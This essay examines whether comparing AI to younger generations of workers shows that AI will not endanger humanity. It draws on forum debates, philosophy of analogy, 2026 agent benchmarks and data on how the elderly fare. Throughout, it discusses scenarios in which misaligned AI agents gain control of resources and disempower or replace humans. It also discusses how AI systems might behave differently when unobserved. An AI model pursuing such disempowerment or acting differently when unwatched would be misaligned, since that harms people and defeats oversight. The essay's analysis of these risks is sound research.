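# Comparing AI with new generations of human workers: when the comparison tells us about the risk from AI and when it does not

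## What is the comparison between AI and a younger generation meant to show?

People who compare AI to a younger generation argue that AI systems could take over most of humanity's work and resources without threatening humanity. Their reason is that each generation takes over the jobs, property and offices of the one before it, and the old mostly come to no harm. Similar arguments compare AI to immigrants, distant descendants or unusually clever people. All of these are analogies from a familiar case, such as human generations, to one that nobody has seen yet, a world full of capable AI.

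The sharpest version comes from Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI. He made it in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, where Vasco Grilo had shared a paper by Cohen and Hutter on 30 April 2024. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2024) argues that an AI trained only to copy human behaviour would probably not wipe out humanity. Barnett accepted the conclusion but objected to the reasoning. He later commented that humans would probably become an ever smaller part of the world as AI systems became a larger one, and he compared their position to that of hunter-gatherers facing industrial societies. He therefore thought AI carried a great risk to humanity, even if the outcome might not be very bad morally, since humans are not the only beings that matter.

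Grilo answered on 1 May. He agreed that the human share would shrink but denied that a great risk followed from this. People born after 1960, he wrote, are no great risk to people born before 1960, although the older group controls less and less of the world's resources. In the last message of the exchange, Barnett replied that the young do pose a risk in some ordinary senses. They could vote to cut medical spending, which would cause some older people to die sooner, or to raise taxes on accumulated wealth, which would fall mostly on the old. He thought such things had happened many times, though he named no instance. He also suspected that they disagreed partly about the time frame, since he had only the long term in mind and was not so worried about the short or medium term.

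Written out in full, the comparison needs four premises to reach its conclusion.

1. People born before 1960 control a shrinking share of the world's resources, and people born later control a growing share.
2. That shift does not make the people born later a great risk to the people born before 1960.
3. AI systems will control a growing share of the world's resources, and biological humans a shrinking share.
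4. Whatever keeps the shift between cohorts from being dangerous will also operate in the shift from humans to AI systems.
5. Therefore the shift from humans to AI systems does not make AI systems a great risk to humans.

Grilo's comment contains the first three premises but not premise 4. He did not quite assert line 5 either. He wrote only that a great risk "does not follow" from a shrinking share, and premises 1 and 2 are enough to support that. They describe a group whose share is shrinking, though hardly anyone sees a great danger in it, so a shrinking share cannot prove danger by itself. This is a parity argument, which faults a line of reasoning because the same reasoning would prove something false about a parallel case. Anyone who wants to conclude that AI is safe also needs premise 4.

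Like an older generation giving way to a younger one, the hunter-gatherers in Barnett's example saw their share of the world fall nearly to nothing, but for many of them the result was disaster. Something other than the falling share must therefore decide the outcome.

Barnett's direct reply is less of a problem for Grilo's use of the comparison than the distinction Barnett drew earlier in the thread between ability and desire. His points about medical spending and taxes count against premise 2, but not against the likeness between the young and AI. If AI systems endangered humans only as much as young voters endanger pensioners, the danger would be real, but people already handle that kind of danger through budgets and elections. No human has ever taken control of all humanity, which Barnett had earlier put down to a lack of ability and Grilo mostly to a lack of desire. Similarly, the young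 may leave the old in peace because they wish to or because they could not easily do otherwise. Premise 4 requires AI systems with similar wishes in the first case, and AI systems under similar limits in the second.

### The argument that the comparison answers

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has since given a much fuller statement of the inference that Grilo rejected. In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, Grace (2026) argues that mass unemployment and human extinction come together in likely scenarios. Many people instead treat unemployment as a realistic worry and extinction as science fiction, or fear extinction and care little about jobs.

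Grace starts from three expectations: people will build AI that does everything better than humans, they will make it into agents that act in the world on their own, and they will fail to make those agents want the right things. Humans would then live among more capable agents with different goals, and would find it harder to get resources and use them for their own ends. Grace sees an AI that deliberately exterminates everyone as an extreme and unprecedented case of this. People usually turn competence into influence in more ordinary ways, such as earning salaries, investing, forming alliances, persuading each other and taking part in politics. AI systems could beat humans at each of these.

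Grace concedes that if people lost only their salaries, the upheaval would be enormous but probably wouldn't lead to extinction. She argues that they would lose more than that, because she finds it implausible that people no one would employ could still compete in political strategy or public argument. They would keep only as much power as the powerful chose to grant them, which depends on whether the AI systems care about them.

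The generational comparison does show that more capable agents with different goals won't always ruin you. A woman of ninety lives among millions of people who are stronger and quicker than she is, earn more and want different things, and they have not ruined her. Grace could reasonably reply that this woman has lost her wages but kept her savings and her vote, while the people Grace describes lose in every way at once. A defender of the comparison might respond that the very old already live largely on what others choose to grant them, and live tolerably. That is a fair point about the old, but it applies to AI only if AI systems would be as willing to grant people what they need, which is premise 4 again.

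Grace's chain also depends on AI systems having agendas of their own. If they obeyed their owners, mass unemployment would leave everyone else dependent on those owners, and the danger would come from other humans.

### What AI agents do at the end of 2026

Premise 3 is a forecast about AI agents. Unlike a chatbot, which answers one question at a time, an agent takes a goal, divides the work into steps and carries them out with tools such as e-mail, spreadsheets and company databases. The Brazilian business magazine Exame, in *O que os agentes de IA revelam sobre o futuro do trabalho* (2026), gives the example of unpaid bills. A chatbot can suggest the wording of a reminder, while an agent can look up the overdue invoices, write the messages and record that they were sent.

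Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, gave a much looser instruction to Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic. He told it to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. He recounts in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the agent screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects. It then read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. It is unclear whether anyone will pay for them.

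The Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, doesn't rely on anecdotes. It tests AI on 240 real freelance jobs that took people 29 hours on average. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with that of the paid professional and count a job as automated if the AI's version is at least as good, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In October 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of the jobs. On 10 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2's score was 41.3%, almost twice that of the runner-up, according to *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026) on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. The index leaves out manual work, conversations with clients and anything that runs for months, so this score corresponds to much less than 41% of all remote work.

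Tests on an employer's own tasks give less impressive results. Epoch AI, a research institute, gave leading models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models averaged 65% on the marking scheme. After newer models came out, Hong tested six and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

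AI has also sped up the making of AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved at about 1.9 times their earlier pace, mostly because AI helped with the research. The staff still used the models mainly as assistants, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR notes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

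Companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to a count cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. But when Tata Consultancy Services, which sells AI services, surveyed more than 1,300 executives, only 10% of their organisations let AI agents make decisions across several business functions without human approval, according to *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека* by the Russian trade site Sostav.

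These figures describe substitution, in which one kind of worker does a task in place of another and both stay in the economy. Replacement, in which one group takes over nearly all the work, resources or decisions of another, is still a prediction. The agents own nothing, and their earnings go to the people and firms that run them.

### Four things that "a threat to humanity" can mean

Grilo and Barnett both wrote of a "great risk", which could mean at least four outcomes. AI systems might seize control by force or deception, and perhaps kill everyone. People might receive a tiny share of the world's income and still live well on it. People might lose political control, so that they no longer had a say over laws and budgets. Or AI systems might gradually replace humans without attacking them, with fewer humans in each generation.

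Humans can live well on a small share of the world's income. Suppose they now receive all of it, AI multiplies the total by 1,000, and the human share drops to 1%. If the human population stays the same, the average person's income is then ten times what it was.

Barnett had insisted on this distinction two weeks before the exchange with Grilo, when he commented on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024). In that paper, the philosopher Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, meaning that humans will lose the ability to steer what happens to them. Barnett objected that Dung used "disempowerment" for two very different futures. In one, humans get less than 1% of world income but have a high standard of living and are treated decently. Barnett thought this acceptable and roughly what to expect. In the other, AI systems keep humans in permanent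 poverty and oppression, which he thought much worse and less likely. Dung replied that he had mainly meant oppression or extinction.

Wei Dai, another commenter there, doubted that the comfortable future would last. He wrote that others have often killed or dispossessed people who consume a great deal and produce little, such as landlords after communist takeovers. So the four outcomes are distinct ideas, but one may still lead to another, and Grace essentially argues that they do.

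The comparison does not apply to all four in the same way, because some of them ordinarily happen to older generations.

| Outcome | Does it happen to older cohorts? | What the comparison could show about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Violent takeover or extinction | Not as a rule | That a large shift in resources can pass off without it |
| Small share of income, good standard of living | The falling share comes to every cohort; the living standard varies | That people can live well on a shrinking share |
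| Loss of political control | Largely, though they keep their votes | At most, that people can tolerate it |
| Gradual replacement | Completely, by other humans | At most, that people accept it when the successors are human |

The lower half of the table is a problem for anyone who uses the comparison to reassure people about AI. People born before 1960 will hand over every government and company, and nearly all of them will be dead by about 2080. Since the older group loses control and disappears, the comparison cannot show that humans won't lose control to AI systems or disappear. At most, it could show that this outcome is nothing to fear. A defender would then have to explain why people should feel about AI successors as they do about their grandchildren. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Grilo quotes in the thread, has argued that they should.

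Part of the disagreement between the two commenters comes from the difference between "humanity" and "humans". Barnett had written of a risk to "humanity". Grilo changed the word to "humans" and explained in a footnote that people sometimes use "humanity" to include other beings. The change matters more than the footnote suggests. Nobody can join the group of people born before 1960, and it will die out whatever the young do. The comparison therefore fits the individual humans who are alive when AI systems take over, and concerns how the rest of their lives will go. Humanity as a species renews itself with every birth, so it has no set end that a successor could simply outlive.

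Barnett never named the outcome he feared, but his reference to hunter-gatherers and his emphasis on the long term suggest that he meant the human species losing control or being replaced. The two hold similar views about the next few decades. Both expect the human share to shrink, and neither expects a disaster soon.

### Grilo's test of suffering

Grilo said he would consider AI a great risk to humans if he expected them to "suffer significantly more than in their typical lives" while losing control over resources.

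The test's baseline is a merit, because ordinary lives contain illness, bereavement and money trouble, and it would be unfair to blame AI for suffering that people would have gone through anyway. The test also gives the answer both men want about the rich minority shareholder, who has a tiny share of an AI economy and a pleasant life, and it covers the poverty and oppression that Barnett feared more.

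Grilo's test counts only suffering, so it misses the harm of early death. A painless death at forty adds nothing to a person's suffering and may well reduce it, so an AI that killed everyone in their sleep would pass. The test has the same flaw when applied to human cohorts. If voters cut medical spending, as in Barnett's example, a patient who dies at 75 and so escapes ten years of painful decline suffers less than she would have, but most people would still say that the voters had harmed her. Grilo is unlikely to disagree, since two days later, in the same thread, he called the deaths of six billion people terrible without asking how much they would suffer. The test seems to be a quick formula that leaves out some of what he believes.

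A test that counts only suffering also misses loss of control. If AI systems housed, fed and entertained people but never consulted them, those people might suffer less than people do now. Some readers will find that acceptable, and Barnett comes close to saying so about the 1% future, but that view needs an argument, and the test simply assumes it. The word "typical" is also a problem. If it refers to lives around the world today, a well-off pensioner could lose most of what she has and still suffer no more than the typical person.

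A better test is whether people's lives go worse than they would have gone without the change, counting how long they live and how much say they have in their lives as well as how much pain they suffer. This test covers early death, loss of control and the case of the pensioner, but not human extinction. If births fell to zero over two centuries while everyone alive lived long and contentedly, no one's life would have gone worse, but there would be no humans left. The question of whether that is a loss, and to whom, does not arise when we compare cohorts, because the people who follow those born before 1960 are human too.

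## When does an argument from one case to another succeed?

We can't conclude anything about AI's future from the generational comparison without premise 4, that what keeps the shift between cohorts safe will also operate with AI. Every argument by analogy needs a premise like this to get from a source case we know, here the succession of human generations, to a target case that resembles it in some ways, here a world full of capable AI. Nobody has found a formal rule that separates good arguments by analogy from bad ones, as the philosopher Paul Bartha admits in *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But the failed attempts show fairly well what to look for.

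### Likenesses, relations and causes

The economist John Maynard Keynes supplied the basic vocabulary in 1921. The positive analogy consists of the known likenesses between two cases, and the negative analogy of the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of facts about the source case that may or may not have a counterpart in the target case. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, later set the two cases side by side in a table. The generational comparison would look like this:

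| | Younger cohorts and older people | AI systems and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | The newcomers' share of work and resources grows | The same, if forecasts are right |
| Negative analogy | The older group raised the newcomers, who will grow old in turn | Companies train the newcomers, which do not age |
| Neutral analogy | The newcomers mostly respect older people's property and lives | Unknown |

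The conclusion of an argument by analogy always comes from the neutral row, so the question is what would justify moving it up.

Counting similarities is an unreliable way to judge an argument from one case to another, because there is no fixed number of properties to count. John Stuart Mill reasoned that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, the chance that they agree in another is about 0.9. But anyone who wants a higher score can keep adding similarities, such as that young people and AI systems both write e-mails, work for companies and make mistakes in arithmetic. Advocates also tend to list only what helps their case. In *Learning from Learning Machines*, LaCroix and Bengio (2020) compare machine-learning systems with companies. They argue that since AI does better when people leave the desired behaviour implicit than when they spell it out in rules, the same may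 hold for companies. They acknowledge that their table lists several similarities and no differences, yet they call the argument strong.

Besides likeness, Hesse required a causal connection in the source case between the known likenesses and the outcome. She rejected an analogy once someone had shown that the target lacked an essential property or cause. For example, physicists used to reason about heat as if it were a fluid, but then discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. Hesse held that this ruined the analogy because conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow.

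Her demand for a known cause is probably too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" in the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its smell. He knew that metal points attracted the fluid and guessed that they would also attract lightning, although he could not say what connected this property with the other twelve. The guess was correct, but Franklin had ended his list with "Let the experiment be made" rather than ask anyone to take it on trust.

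The psychologist Dedre Gentner offered a different account of which likenesses matter. In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) argued that an analogy carries over the relations between things, not the features of the things themselves. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else. It doesn't matter that both are often cylinders, or that one is much bigger. Gentner also gave priority to relations that belong to a connected system. When physicists compared the atom to the solar system, they carried over the fact that the sun is more massive than the planets, because this helps explain why the planets orbit it. They left out the fact that the sun is hotter, which doesn't help explain the orbits. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) still defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements.

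On this account, critics and defenders of the generational comparison should both look at who depends on whom and who could punish whom. Pointing out that AI systems run on chips while young people have bodies does not defeat the comparison, and the fact that chatbots talk like people does little to support it.

An argument from one case to another can mislead even when the cases share relations. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life may exist on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than Mars was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was probably warmer. But cold hinders life, so the Antarctic microbes are better evidence for life on ancient Mars than on Mars today. Something similar may be true of generations. Older people may be safe because of some way in which the young differ from AI systems, and despite what the two have in common, such as a growing share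 of resources.

Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, proposes that a good argument by analogy states a clear relationship that can be generalised. He requires a known link in the source case between the shared features and the outcome, and reason to think that the same link could hold in the target case. A difference between the cases is relevant, and breaks the second condition, if it removes or changes the cause of the outcome.

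The law provides an example. In 1932, the House of Lords decided that a ginger-beer manufacturer owed reasonable care to a customer made ill by a dead snail in the bottle, because the harm was foreseeable and the customer could not examine the contents. Another court extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair caused a lift to collapse. But the principle did not cover a workman hurt by a defective crane, because he could examine the crane and knew about its defects. A lift resembles a crane much more than it resembles a bottle of ginger beer, but the law treated it like the bottle because neither victim could have checked for the danger.

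### Prediction and parity

Someone who uses the generational comparison to predict that AI will turn out as new generations of workers have must meet both of Bartha's conditions. They must know what protects older people and have reason to think that the same thing would protect humans from AI systems.

Used as a parity argument, the comparison only challenges the inference "They will outnumber and outproduce us, so they threaten us." That inference needs the unstated premise that any group which outnumbers and outproduces another threatens it. The young are a counterexample, and one is enough to refute the premise. It doesn't have to resemble AI in any other way, and it doesn't matter why the old are safe. If they are safe because the young feel affection for them, and AI systems feel none, the comparison gives less support to the prediction that we will be safe from AI, but it still refutes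 the premise.

A critic could weaken the claim from "any group" to "most groups", which one peaceful case cannot refute, but the two sides would then have to agree on which cases to count. A better answer is to add a premise that is true of AI and false of the young. For example, the critic could argue that AI systems threaten us because they will outnumber and outproduce us, they will want things that conflict with our survival, and nothing will stop them from taking those things. The young are not a counterexample to this argument.

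The new premise has to bear on the conclusion. AI systems, unlike young people, consist of software, but adding this to the argument does not explain why anyone would be in danger. The critic also has to show that the premise is true, or at least likely, which is much harder than thinking of it. The main effect of a parity argument is that the critic has to do this work.

A defender may be able to find a peaceful human parallel for each of the critic's premises separately. For example, the young also want different things from the old, and most middle-aged men could overpower their elderly relatives. But the critic relies on all the premises together, so the defender needs a group that was more productive, had conflicting aims, faced no effective resistance and still did no harm. The industrial societies that met hunter-gatherers fit the first three conditions better than the young do, and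 they did a great deal of harm.

Grilo's remark about people born after 1960 therefore does not answer Grace, whose argument already includes AI agents with the wrong goals.

A defender can also make the more modest claim that a peaceful outcome is plausible enough to investigate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between analogies that make a conclusion probable and analogies that show only that it is worth considering. Darwin thought that the selection practised by breeders, together with what he knew of the struggle for existence, made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree". He then examined how many facts the idea could explain. A modest claim suits this subject because, as Easwaran notes in a review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, arguments by analogy are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones, and people typically use them when they don't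 yet understand a subject well enough to use anything better.

### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

Barnett, who drew the comparison with hunter-gatherers, distrusts most analogies about AI risk. In 2024 he collected examples from well-known people in the field. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likened AI to a superior alien species that we invite to be our slaves. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared it to nuclear weapons. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, repeated a comparison with people who raise lion cubs or baby chimpanzees, in which even a well-raised chimpanzee could tear off your face as an adult.

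Barnett asked why she chose a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been just as valid. He accepted that the chimpanzee comparison shows that a bad outcome is logically possible, but denied that it shows one is likely. He complained that people choose such comparisons for the picture they evoke. Some people also argue from evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes. Humans don't make that their goal, so these people infer that AI systems won't adopt the goals they are trained for either. Barnett replied that one could equally compare AI training with what a person learns within a lifetime. He wanted people to rely much less on analogies and argue directly about how AI systems work.

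Barnett then described the future he expected, calling it a picture, not an argument. AI systems would fill roles made for humans and would probably share many of our concepts, since they learn from our data. People would inspect them and select the ones they trusted. He considered this a fairly simple extension of existing trends.

One commenter replied that Barnett was still reasoning by comparison. The AI systems in question don't exist yet, so Barnett could only appeal to his expectations, and he gave no detailed model of how he had reached them. The commenter wrote that with an explicit analogy, everyone can at least see the argument.

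The reply is right that trends do not continue by themselves. Anyone who expects much more capable models to behave as well as today's assumes that whatever makes today's models behave well will keep working. This is premise 4, with earlier AI systems as the source case. Still, extrapolating from today's models has an advantage over arguing from the chimpanzee. Today's models and their successors are trained in broadly similar ways, and researchers can measure whether behaviour changes as models become more capable.

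We can also use Bartha's method to answer Barnett's question about the two animals. Hand-reared chimpanzees and golden retrievers both grow up among people, so upbringing cannot explain why the dog is safer. Breeding probably can, because for thousands of years people have kept the dogs that got on with them. Which animal is the better comparison for AI then depends on whether training shapes an AI system's aims as deeply as breeding shaped the dog's, or only teaches it to behave while it is small. Barnett expects people to select the AI systems they trust, which supports the comparison with the dog, provided people can tell which systems deserve that trust.

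*Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them*, a blog post from June 2023, recommends narrower claims such as "This aspect of AI is like X". For instance, the comparison of AI with a new species may fit some future robot with its own goals but not most AI systems. The comparison with new generations of workers needs similar care, because AI systems might compete for jobs much as young workers do but have nothing like a young worker's attachment to her parents.

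### "But AI is different"

Critics can answer any reassuring precedent by saying that AI is different. The 2026 post *But AI is different* objects to this reply and gives three examples. The first precedent is that people have controlled coerced populations for millennia, which suggests that they could control AI. Critics reply that slaves had broadly human goals and limited power, while a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. The second is that humans and chimpanzees don't single-mindedly pursue one goal, so AI systems need not either. Critics reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would find ways to do so that we cannot foresee. The third is that no firm dismisses its programmers to buy more computing power, which suggests that AI would face obstacles to improving itself. Critics reply that a more advanced system would get round the obstacles we see.

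In each exchange, someone dismisses a precedent by imagining a strong enough system. The post calls this self-sealing, because no evidence about existing systems can count against a claim about imaginary ones. It says such reasoning is why people with the same information put the risk at anything from 1% to 50%. It also notes that scholars with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery and how much the internet added to economic output. Predictions about an unprecedented system, made by reasoning alone, should be even less reliable.

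A commenter replied that historical precedent also has limits as evidence. Electricity, television and the internet did not automate all mental work, but this is weak evidence about whether AI will, because there is a much clearer mechanism by which AI could. The commenter saw no good alternative to conceptual arguments for judging how likely humans are to lose control, but accepted the need for humility when making them.

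A good argument that a precedent doesn't apply to AI names a cause that protected people in the past and would now be missing. One such argument is that young people treat the old well because they expect to be old themselves, and others can check how much this explains. Saying that a superintelligence would find a way round anything is a poor answer to a precedent because it names no such cause. Claims about AI's power can sometimes be checked against evidence too. The post says that current systems show no self-improvement. METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress is relevant to that claim, though it falls well short of showing that AI improves itself without people.

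The reply also applies to alarming precedents. If a strong enough system cannot be compared with human generations at all, it cannot be compared with industrial societies and hunter-gatherers either, and the critics can no longer use one of their best examples.

A dispute about reference classes underlies much of this. A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable when estimating how often something happens. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, class AI as a normal technology, whose effects spread gradually. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that gradual effects don't make a technology normal, since a slow transformation can still be unlike any earlier one. AI could also be classed with new generations, immigrants or conquering peoples, and each choice changes the forecast.

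One reader of Barnett's essay suggested that a reference class is good to the extent that it is uncontroversial. When each side answers the other's reference class with its own, they are only exchanging analogies. By that standard, nobody has a usable base rate for what happens when a more capable kind of agent arrives. Rival classes can still help if we compare them. Generational change and industrial expansion both moved resources from one group to another, with very different results, so we can look for causes that were present in the first and missing from the second. Kinship and shared law are obvious candidates.

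### A test in three steps

These arguments suggest a way to test any comparison between AI and a group of people:

1. Name the cause of the good outcome in the source case.
2. Ask whether that cause operates in the target case.
3. Say what observation would show it.

Suppose a farmer leaves eggs on a table by her gate, with a tin for the money. Nearly everyone in the village pays. She wonders whether this would also work at a railway station ten miles away, with the same eggs, price and tin.

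She first has to work out why the villagers pay. They may be honest, or they may worry that a neighbour will see them. Honesty could well keep people paying at the station too, since commuters may be as honest as villagers, but fear of the neighbours won't, because hardly anyone there knows anyone else. Years of full tins fit both explanations. She needs to check the tin when the two explanations predict different results, such as on a holiday weekend when walkers from elsewhere pass her gate, or on winter evenings when nobody can see the table. If the money still matches the eggs, selling them the same way at the station may well work.

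Honesty and the neighbours may both play a part, and the effect of losing one depends on how they combine. If either would be enough by itself, she can lose one without losing money. If most people pay because they are honest and the neighbours deter the remaining thieves, she will lose some eggs at the station, where the neighbours aren't watching. The peace between generations probably also has several causes, so for each one we need to ask whether the others would be enough without it.

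Once she knows the cause, she hardly needs the village example. If she were sure that honest people pay whether or not anyone is watching, she would only need to find out whether commuters are honest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says of analogies in general that a known general rule applies directly to the target, which makes the source case unnecessary. This is close to the direct argument Barnett wanted. The analogy helps us find the cause, but we need evidence about AI to tell whether the same cause is present there.

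Sometimes nobody can complete the first step. In 1934, the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that meperidine, a compound chemically similar to morphine, made mice curl their tails into an S. Morphine was the only other substance he knew to do that, so he guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain, even though he didn't know everything that determines a drug's effects. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually humans confirmed his guess. Testing on animals first would probably have revealed a serious mistake before it could hurt a patient.

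The farmer can also recover from a mistake, since she would lose only a few dozen eggs in a bad week at the station. People who hand most of their work and resources to AI systems may be unable to take back either. They need to observe how the systems behave before handing over that much, in situations where a system could do some small harm and has reason to think nobody is watching.

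## Why do older people usually keep their lives and property as the young take over?

To judge whether the peace between generations would extend to AI, we first need to know how peaceful relations between generations are, and then what keeps them peaceful. The best figures come from the United States, where the Federal Reserve estimates how household wealth is divided by age and year of birth.

### What older people own and receive

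The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* group together everyone born before 1946. That group held nearly 80% of household wealth at the end of the 1980s, according to Pathless Path's *Is The Boomer Blockade Over?* (2026), a newsletter article whose author analyzed the accounts with an AI model. The group now holds about 12%, according to the personal-finance site SmartAsset. The share held by baby boomers, born between 1946 and 1964, peaked at 57.6% in late 2016 and has since fallen to 51%, while millennials' share has risen from 4% to 11%. *Economic Heterogeneity Indicators*, by Chakrabarti, Emanuel and colleagues, also finds that wealth per household has grown especially fast among people under 40 since the pandemic.

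So premise 1 of the generational comparison is true. An older cohort's share of wealth shrinks largely because its members die. While they live, older people are the richest part of the population. Americans over 70 own 31% of household wealth, up from 19% in 1989, according to the business magazine Fortune (2025). People under 40 own about 7%. Even Americans born before 1946, all now 80 or over, hold 12% of the wealth, though they are roughly 4% of the population.

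Older Americans have a share of resources well above their share of the population. If AI systems took over most resources, living humans would have a share far below their numbers. The safety of older Americans is therefore weak evidence about what would happen to humans in that position.

Older people who own very little are a better test than the average older person, and they live mainly on public money. Smetters (2026), in *How Federal Spending is Distributed by Age*, divided $4.4 trillion of US federal spending by age group and found that it came to $43,700 for each person aged 65 or over, $7,300 for each person aged 26 to 64 and $4,300 for each person under 26. Federal figures exaggerate the gap, because states and towns pay for most schooling. Over the next decade, however, Social Security (the public pension) and Medicare (health insurance for older people) will grow from 45% to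 52% of federal spending other than interest, according to a congressional report described in Iron Mountain Daily News' *Government spending on seniors' benefits soon to make up majority of federal budget* (2026). The pattern is similar elsewhere. The OECD's *Old-age pensions* reports that its member countries, most of them rich, spent an average of 9.4% of national income on old age in 2023, or about a fifth of government spending.

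Older people also vote more. In the 2024 presidential election, turnout was 74.7% among citizens aged 65 and over and 47.7% among those aged 18 to 24, according to USAFacts' *How does voter turnout in the US differ by state, age, sex, and race?* But older people are still a minority of voters. About 62 million Americans are 65 or over, so at that rate they cast at most 46 million of the 154 million votes reported in the U.S. Census Bureau's *2024 Presidential Election Voting and Registration Tables Now Available* (2025). They could not have voted themselves $43,700 each without the support of many younger people.

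### When the old have lost their lives or incomes

In other societies the old have done much worse. The anthropologist Anthony Glascock, who studied the treatment of the aged in non-industrial societies with Feinman, found that people killed the old in about one-fifth of his worldwide sample and treated them unsupportively in some way in 84%. Sokolovsky's *Status of Older People* adds that the same society often supported some of its old people and hastened the deaths of others, depending partly on whether they could still manage the basic tasks of life. Someone honoured as an adviser at sixty might be abandoned at seventy-five if they could no longer do so.

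The one-fifth figure is rough, because much of the evidence comes from brief, unclear remarks in books on other subjects. Some famous stories are probably folklore, such as the Japanese one about carrying old women up a mountain to die. But enough of the accounts are sound to show that humans do not always spare their elders. According to TED's summary of the geographer Jared Diamond, the killings typically happened among nomads or in harsh climates where resources were scarce. A band that moves camp every few days may have to choose between carrying a sick old man and carrying a child.

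Rich countries instead take money from the old, usually in small amounts. The OECD lists recent savings: the Slovak Republic is freezing an annual bonus pension from 2026 to 2028, the Netherlands has abolished a supplement to the state pension, and Austria and Belgium now give larger pensions a fixed increase instead of a full percentage rise. Many of the larger changes affect people who have not yet retired. Denmark will raise its pension age to 70 from 2040, and Korea will raise contributions from 9% of pay to 13% by 2033. When Italy let two early-retirement schemes lapse, people who had already qualified kept their rights.

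Inflation can do more damage without anyone voting for it. At 7% a year, a fixed pension loses half its value in about ten years. The German hyperinflation of 1923 wiped out nearly all the value of savings held in marks, and retired people had little chance to earn them back.

Premise 2, that the young pose no great risk to the old, therefore holds for rich countries today, but it did not hold for frail people in many poorer societies, even though the young there were just as human and as closely related to them.

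### Family, votes, law and time

The farmer in the last section could learn why people paid for her eggs by checking the tin when nobody was watching. We can test the causes of peace between generations in a similar way, by looking at how old people fare when one of those causes is missing.

Family ties are an obvious possible reason. Baker and Jacobsen (2024), in *Cultural Transmission, Property Rights, and Treatment of the Elderly*, argue that affection for the old comes partly from the effort parents put into teaching their children respect, which the children later repay in proportion. They draw on a 1945 survey of 71 societies by Leo Simmons, who wrote that respect for old age "has resulted from social discipline". They turned his notes into numerical indices and found that societies that taught children to revere the old also tended to treat them well, with a correlation of 0.45 (1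 would be a perfect match). Good treatment was about as strongly correlated with old people's role as advisers, at 0.43. The samples are small and have gaps, and the correlations don't show whether the teaching causes the good treatment, since adults who already treat their elders well may simply pass the habit on.

In rich countries, old people without children keep their homes and pensions much as parents do, so family ties are not necessary to protect the old. Family ties aren't sufficient either, since the killings of old people that Glascock describes took place in small communities where nearly everyone was a relative or neighbour, and the killer was often the victim's son.

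Voting power explains how much money an age group gets better than it explains how safe the group is. People under 26, most of whom are too young to vote, own very little and receive about a tenth as much federal money per head as retired people do. Yet few people would call middle-aged voters a great risk to children. Something other than votes keeps children safe, and presumably it helps protect their grandparents too.

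A third possible reason is that general laws protect property whatever the owner's age. Simmons thought that "property rights have been lifesavers for the aged". An old herder who can no longer chase cattle may still own them, so a young man who wants a few needs his agreement. In a modern country, the same courts and banks protect the savings of people aged 30 and 80. A proposal to cancel the title deeds of everyone over 70 would also alarm owners approaching that age, because they would soon lose theirs.

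Robin Hanson wants to use this mechanism between humans and their successors, including machines. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he recommends strictly enforcing retirement and bequest contracts, so that each generation can save for its old age and pay the next one to keep particular loyalties. He expects descendants to hesitate before breaking such contracts, because their own economy would depend on people keeping contracts. Whether AI systems would hesitate once they were strong enough is a separate question about enforcement.

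The human evidence that property protects the old is more mixed than Simmons's remark suggests. Baker and Jacobsen's index of property rights, trade and money had almost no correlation with good treatment of the old (0.05). One likely reason is that where hunters have no exclusive right to their catch, customs of sharing feed the old as well. Property can also endanger its owner. On the Kenyan coast, children have accused ageing parents of witchcraft and killed them for what they owned, according to people who shelter the victims. Even when the law protects property, savings can lose their value. A commenter on Hanson's post points out that hyperinflation would wipe out all the old wealth without anyone breaking a contract.

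Turnover between generations is also slow. By Pathless Path's figures, the average new head of a large American company was born in 1960 for appointments made in 2010 and in 1967 for those made in 2025, a shift of only seven years in fifteen. The typical American inherits at about 51. Newcomers spend decades working under older people who can teach, promote or dismiss them, and by the time they take charge they have savings of their own to protect. Generations also have no clear line between them that would divide people into two sides. A man of 55 is old to his apprentice and young to his mother, so it would be hard for "the young" to form a coalition that acts together against outsiders.

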